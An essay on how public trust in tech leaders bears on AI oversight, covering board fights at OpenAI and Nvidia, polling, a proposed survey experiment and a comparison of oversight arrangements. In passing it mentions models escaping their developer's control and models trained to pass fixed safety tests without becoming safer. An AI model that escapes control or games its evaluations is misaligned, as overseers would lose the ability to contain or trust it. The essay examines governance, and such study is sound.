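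Personal loyalty is only one explanation for the employees' threat to leave. The directors said little about their reasons for the dismissal, so employees had no good way to judge whether it was fair. Many held stakes in the company that would have lost much of their value if it had collapsed. Microsoft had offered to hire those who left, so they risked little by making the threat.

The OpenAI staff's open letter called for the directors to resign but also asked for new independent directors, so the staff did not reject oversight in principle. Both demands make sense for people who trust a leader and think the current board misjudged him. A poll of those employees that week might have found nearly unanimous support for an independent board, even as they forced one out. People who trust a leader may keep asking for a check on him but object whenever it goes against him.

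### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Nvidia's board reversed itself in a similar way three years later. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive, president and director. On the same day the board appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, after 33 years under Huang without one. Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. The Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. President Trump later said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

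Jones told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. In between, current and former employees, investors and other supporters, including Musk, signed a petition for his return. Paul Graham, founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake.

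Loyalty to Huang was not the only influence on the board's decision to reinstate him. President Trump called for the reinstatement, took credit for it, and said that he had in effect been represented at the board (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia said that input from senior levels of the government had convinced the directors that Huang posed no security risk. The directors may have had good reason to trust that input, since the government knows more about espionage than they do, but they may also have found it hard to refuse a president who controls the licences for selling chips abroad.

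The directors also had a financial reason to bring Huang back. Nvidia's shares opened at $165.57 on the day of his return, up 33% from about $124. They had reached $239.24 in October, so the company had lost nearly half its value in about a month. Investors were also worried about export investigations and AI shares in general, so Huang's absence did not cause all of the fall. But a director with no loyalty to Huang could have voted the same way because of the share price.

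Oversight from outside the company lasted longer than the board's resistance. Huamani and Madhani reported that Huang was still due to speak to three House committees, and Nolan reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened a civil investigation into Nvidia's disclosures. Congressional committees and regulators don't depend on Nvidia's share price or its engineers, so neither a fall in the shares nor resignations would threaten them. A president can put pressure on federal agencies, however, so a founder with friends in the White House could still influence them.

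### What the public made of it

The wider public did not share the industry's enthusiasm for Huang. In a YouGov poll conducted between 13 and 16 November, 54% of Americans said his affair had compromised national security and 17% said it had not. After he was reinstated, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found that about twice as many called the decision a bad idea as a good one. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* describes a survey on the administration's role in the affair.

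| Poll | Respondents | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 27–30 November 2026 | 1,633 US citizens | Approve of Trump's involvement | 19% | 60% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 30 November–1 December 2026 | 1,121 likely voters | Administration justified in pushing for Huang's return | 32% | 48% |

The gap between opponents and supporters was 41 points in one poll and 16 in the other. Likely voters differ from all citizens, and a person can dislike the president's involvement but think it justified. Both questions also prompt people to judge Trump, so the answers are weak evidence about trust in Huang. YouGov's question on whether the reinstatement was a good idea is a better measure of that trust, though people who knew of Trump's role may have been judging him there too.

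According to Verasight, 45% of Americans did not know who Huang was in April, and for many of them the scandal must have been their introduction to him. Nvidia (2026) reported that 99% of its employees approved of him in a ranking by Glassdoor, a website where staff review their employers. People who post reviews are not a random sample, and the soaring share price will have kept many of them happy. Even so, Huang had fervent support among people who knew him and had a stake in his success, but little elsewhere.

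These polls are about a scandal, not AI safety, so they don't measure demand for AI oversight. They could still help test whether trust in a leader weakens demand for checks. Economist/YouGov (2026) also asked respondents whether they viewed Huang favourably, so a researcher could compare his admirers' and critics' opinions of the reinstatement. If 18% still viewed him favourably, as in April, the sample would include about 290 admirers, enough to detect a large difference. The most useful comparison would be between admirers and people with no opinion of him.

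### An experiment that could separate the three predictions

Real cases mix loyalty with money and politics, but an experiment can change who is asking for trust and keep everything else the same. Researchers could show people a promise not to release any AI model that fails its safety tests, attributed at random to a named leader, an unnamed AI company or a public body that develops AI. They would then rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they wanted outside inspectors, whom the promiser could not dismiss, to check whether the promise had been kept.

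With about 390 people per group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 SD between any two groups, while limiting the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The formula is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. A difference of 0.2 SD is modest. If half of one group scored above a certain point on the scale, about 58% of the other group would.

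Nearly everyone supports safety rules that involve little sacrifice, so the question should mention a downside, such as a year's delay to useful products. Researchers should also ask about inspecting the whole industry. If reading the leader's promise lowers the demand for checks on his company but not on its rivals, people are probably responding to him and not to a general feeling that AI is safe.

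Everyone would need to rate their trust in several leaders, preferably a few days earlier so that the question doesn't influence their later answers. If trust replaces oversight, naming the leader should lower demand for oversight among people who trust him and make little difference to people who have no opinion of him. If distrust drives the demand, naming him should raise it among people who distrust him.

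Testing whether admirers adopt a leader's call for rules requires a fourth group. They would read the same promise from the same leader, plus a sentence in which he asks for outside inspectors. If admirers do adopt his call, that sentence should raise their demand for oversight. A fifth group, who read no promise, would show whether promises lower the demand whoever makes them, as Malhotra and colleagues found for plastic packaging. Five groups of 392 would require 1,960 people.

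Comparing admirers with everyone else requires many more people. Researchers would need 1,176 strong admirers of the leader to have 392 in each of the three original groups. At the rates Verasight found, they would have to contact about 6,900 people to find enough strong admirers of Musk and about 23,500 for Amodei. Including people with a mildly favourable view would cut the numbers to about 3,500 and 9,800, but the researchers would then be studying weaker trust.

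Inattentive respondents would also increase the sample size needed. About 39% of the respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey failed an attention check. If that many people ignored the text, a true difference of 0.2 SD would shrink to about 0.12, and each group would need about 1,050 people. Researchers could reduce the problem by showing the promise as a short video or by asking respondents who made it before they continue.

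People associate Musk with his politics, his wealth and his car company as well as AI, so if the experiment finds a difference between him and an unnamed company, any of these could explain it. Including an unnamed chief executive would help separate the effect of a person from the effect of a famous name, and using several leaders would show whether the results depend on Musk. Researchers should preferably use a promise that the leader has really made. If they invent one, they should tell participants afterwards.

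Even a well-run experiment of this kind varies who makes a promise, not how much people trust him. Trust in a leader usually builds over years, and reading a paragraph won't create it. People who already trust Musk may also differ from others in ways the survey doesn't measure. Researchers could better test whether trust affects demand for inspectors by giving a random half of the participants true information about how well the leader had kept earlier safety promises, checking that this changed their trust in him, and then measuring whether their demand for inspectors also changed.

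## What do these patterns of trust mean for governing AI?

Governments can regulate AI without public trust, but many researchers argue that trust helps them do it better. They reason that people who trust an institution are more likely to accept its right to make rules, which makes them more likely to obey. Trusted institutions also find it easier to get laws passed, and governments can leave more to the promises of companies they trust. Each claim holds in some cases, but most are weaker for the few firms that build the most capable models.

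### Trust and the right to make rules

Sociologists call an authority legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it holds its power rightfully. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes this from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the right goals safely. Even if a chatbot gave good answers, people might still ask who authorised its maker to decide which questions it refuses. Abiri's main example is social media, which gave people new ways to speak and organise while many of them questioned why a few firms should set the rules for public speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify its having so much power.

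Social media also shows that companies can operate for a long time without legitimacy. Billions of people kept using the platforms, so the firms' low standing hurt them mostly through regulation and bad publicity.

People can also see an institution as legitimate without trusting it to do its job well. Most Americans doubt that their government will regulate AI effectively, but they still prefer it to the companies as the judge of safety disputes, perhaps because voters can replace it. Abiri proposes making AI rules in bodies that people already recognise, explaining the rules in familiar terms, and giving anyone affected a real chance to appeal, none of which requires people to like the officials.

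### Who has to comply?

The best-known evidence that legitimacy leads to obedience comes from research on everyday laws. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about offences such as speeding and littering. Those who thought the authorities deserved obedience reported breaking fewer laws, even after he accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught.

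Sargent and colleagues warn that people may likewise resist AI oversight, even if it is technically sound, when they distrust whoever provides it. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect people to comply more readily with rules that match their preferences. But neither survey measured compliance, and most people will never have to comply with a rule about catastrophic AI risk. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

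When a large company decides whether to file a safety report, its lawyers will weigh the penalty and the chance of an inspection. Its opinion of the regulator matters too, since a company that thinks an agency is acting on a political grudge has more reason to fight it in court. The public's opinion of the regulator matters more for rules that apply to many people, such as a ban on removing the safeguards from an AI model that anyone can download.

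### Has public opinion moved the law?

Public support could also influence AI governance through elections. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that the American approach to AI, which favours innovation, industry leadership and national rules, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. The mismatch is mostly about purpose, since Americans' only strong preference in the experiment was for putting safety before innovation.

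The European approach came closest to what people wanted, but public pressure may not be the reason. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and Germany was the only EU country in the experiment. European politicians may share their voters' caution, or Europeans may have come to like the kind of rules they already have.

Americans have favoured caution about AI for years, but this has not produced a federal law. In 2018, 82% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents agreed that AI and robots need careful management. One reason there is still no law is that few people vote on the subject. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1% mentioned technology.

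Suppose 80% of voters want a safety law, but only 2% of all voters care enough to vote on it, and they also split 80 to 20 in favor. A candidate who supports the law then wins 1.6% of the electorate on this issue, and a rival who opposes it wins 0.4%, a gap of 1.2 points. That could decide a close race, but an industry that opposes the law might make up the difference with campaign money.

Politicians may also hear more from some voters than others. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated people, high earners, and people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did but supported government rules more strongly. If politicians listen mainly to these groups, they may pass laws that give government a large role but put less weight on safety than the public wants.

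Accidents seem to have influenced Congress more directly than polls have. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover the containment of AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) said that AI safety became much more prominent in politics over a summer of such incidents, after a draft of the bill first circulated in June. Lundgren and Tallberg note that opinion on nuclear power has also responded strongly to major events. An accident can change the minds of voters and politicians at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether voters influenced the politicians.

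Distrust can also create political support for regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* found heavier regulation of business in less trusting countries, so laws to regulate an industry may be harder to pass once it wins the public's trust.

### When companies make promises

Few Americans trust AI companies enough to rely on their promises, but officials decide whether to accept those promises instead of passing a law. President Trump accepted promises instead of a law in the voluntary deal of September 2026.

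Even a company that deserves trust may be unable to keep some promises alone. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. But he thought it would limit the pace of its most advanced development only if the whole industry did the same. If so, even people who believe Anthropic means well have a reason to want a law, because a law could bind its rivals too.

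### Are polls any guide to competence?

Critics can reasonably object that the public doesn't know who is competent to oversee AI. Half of Americans had not heard of Dario Amodei, and the "independent experts" whom people trust most are usually unnamed. Few people could tell whether a test of a model's ability to help make a biological weapon was any good. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued more generally in *The Phantom Public* (1925) that the public could not judge the substance of most policies and should instead judge whether the people in charge were following settled rules.

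The objection is right about technical skill. If a government renamed a weak agency the "Independent AI Safety Institute", its trust ratings might rise while its tests stayed just as bad. But people don't need technical skill to see a conflict of interest, such as a company grading its own product. Experts also disagree about AI risk, so someone has to choose which experts to appoint and how much danger to accept. Those are political choices, and a poll can show which ones the public would reject.

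In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust is good only when it is well placed, so people should trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust those who aren't. She was responding to widespread complaints of a crisis of trust and calls to restore it. Well-placed trust is a better aim than popularity or more trust for its own sake. If a publicity campaign raised the share of Americans who trust AI company leaders from 24% to 48% while the companies went on cutting corners, the public would be worse off.

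O'Neill also doubted that polls measure trust, because people who say they distrust companies still drink the water and eat the food those companies sell. That argument is weak where people have no alternative. It is even weaker for AI safety, since someone may use a chatbot every day without any view on whether its maker could contain a dangerous model.

She thought the targets and audits that governments imposed on professions such as teaching and medicine often distorted the work, because people concentrated on whatever the auditors measured. She wanted independent judges who understood the work and could explain their findings. An AI inspector who only checked that a company had filed its paperwork would not meet that standard.

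### Who decides, and who can replace them

O'Neill's argument is a reason to ask whether people who trust none of the parties could find out if an arrangement was working. That depends partly on whose judgement the arrangement relies on. Anthropic's filing contains two examples, and a third is in a draft AI safety bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026.

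| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Company executives | The company's board |
| Founder control, as planned at Anthropic | Seven co-founders | No outsider, while at least three remain |
| Company trust, as at Anthropic | Five trustees, through the directors they elect | The trustees, who elect their successors |
| Private evaluators, as in Anthropic's draft bill | The evaluators' staff | The company, by hiring another evaluator |
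| Public agency, such as the European Commission | Officials | Elected politicians |
| International body | Inspectors and member governments | Member governments |

### Promises and founders

Voluntary commitments are quick and cheap, but executives can change them. Sargent and colleagues cite Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and an internal AI council at Alphabet, Google's parent company, as examples of internal review. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such reviews have ever stopped a release.

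Outsiders can check a company's promise not to release dangerous models only if the company announces in advance which test result would stop a release. Otherwise, the company alone decides what counts as dangerous. It could, for example, promise to hold back any model that lets beginners complete a particular laboratory task more than 20% of the time. If outsiders ran the test, the public could see whether the company kept its promise. But a fixed test goes out of date, and engineers may learn to pass it without making the model safer. The company could also still break its promise and accept the bad press.

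Founder control relies on a few people whom outsiders can't remove. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders keep this power even if they give away most of their wealth in the company, and issuing new shares can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's votes, so other investors have a say mainly when the founders are divided.

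Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. That is an argument for trusting particular people, but the company has also planned for their departure, which Weber would have recognised as planned routinization. The special share disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms.

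Anyone can check who controls Anthropic by reading its filings, because American law punishes false statements in them. To check how the founders use that control, outsiders would need to see how they voted the special share and when they put safety ahead of sales. Founder control prevents investors from forcing a risky release, but it also prevents outsiders from stopping one that the founders want.

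Investors may not mind. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter in which tech companies with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But those returns don't reflect the harm an AI accident could do to people who own no shares.

### A trust inside the company

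Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to limit what the founders and investors can do. It has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who elect and can remove most of the directors. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, is one of the trustees. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing the directors, who supervise the executives.

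The trustees' power to choose most of the board matters little if they don't use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have regained their majority at any time by filling the seat.

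Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman against a similar overseer and won, even though they had no right to overrule it. Because the trust controls Anthropic's board, stock exchange rules exempt the company from having to make its committee for nominating directors independent. KSL reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

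loops wrote that the agreement governing the trust was not public, and neither was a separate agreement on voting. Publishing both would let outsiders see when the trustees can act and who can stop them. The trustees could also report each year what information they asked for, what they received and whether they had removed a director. Such reports might make them less candid with executives, and would have to leave out security weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

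Even with publication, Abiri's objection to Meta's board would still apply to Anthropic's trustees. They may restrain how Anthropic uses its power, but the public has no part in choosing them.

### Evaluators whom the company pays

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's story. The evaluators would have to report any imminent danger the bill covers within 72 hours of finishing their work.

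Hashim pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to meet standards and get licences. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Making the fee independent of the result doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, and the developer is 90% likely to rehire it after a favourable report but only 40% likely after a critical one. A critical report doesn't reduce the evaluator's income this year, but it lowers its expected income next year by $1 million (0.5 × $2 million).

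An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

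An AI scheme could copy all three changes and charge every developer to finance the fund. It would be harder to run than Gujarat's, because few people are qualified to evaluate AI models, and many of them have probably worked for the companies or would like to. Testing an unreleased model also takes more skill than measuring smoke, and every evaluator with access could leak or steal the model.

### An agency that can stop a release

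Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it would not also be instructed to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

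The threshold also works poorly for unlikely disasters. If a model had a 1% chance of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, but a company's lawyers could argue that a 1% chance isn't an imminent risk.

The draft would also override state laws on the most advanced AI and give the department no power to set its own safety standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules. After a backlash, the company agreed to revise the draft's wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

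The court procedure sensibly guards against a president using an agency to punish a company he dislikes. Hashim thought the bill reflected Anthropic's experience with a capricious administration. A judge can check the agency's reasons, but a dangerous model might stay on sale while the two sides argue.

The European Union puts the burden of going to court on the company. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but an appeal doesn't automatically suspend it.

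Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it offers little protection against accidents inside a laboratory.

People who trust neither the companies nor the officials could check an agency if it published its test methods and its reasons for acting or not acting, and if outside scientists could repeat some of its tests. The agency would have to pay enough to attract engineers whom the companies also want. It would also delay useful products, and companies might withhold models from the market. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders would limit political pressure but make a bad leader harder to remove.

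### Inspectors from rival countries

An international body would depend least on any one person or government. Sargent and colleagues describe one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would keep a register of approved operators, inspect the sites where companies train models, and receive live technical reports from systems in use. Shared rules would also make it harder for developers to avoid strict regulation by moving to another country.

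Such a body could be designed for countries that don't trust each other. American and Chinese inspectors could visit a site together, take the same measurements and report separately, so neither government would have to rely on the other's report. But AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because someone can copy a model onto a set of drives and leave the original in place. Inspectors could more easily count the large clusters of chips needed to train such models, but they couldn't prove that no copies existed.

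The political obstacles are also the greatest. Companies would have to show trade secrets to people from rival countries, and governments might have to let foreigners into military sites. International cooperation lost much of its American support when Fathom's survey question mentioned ceding control, and a real treaty would probably require larger concessions than the question described.
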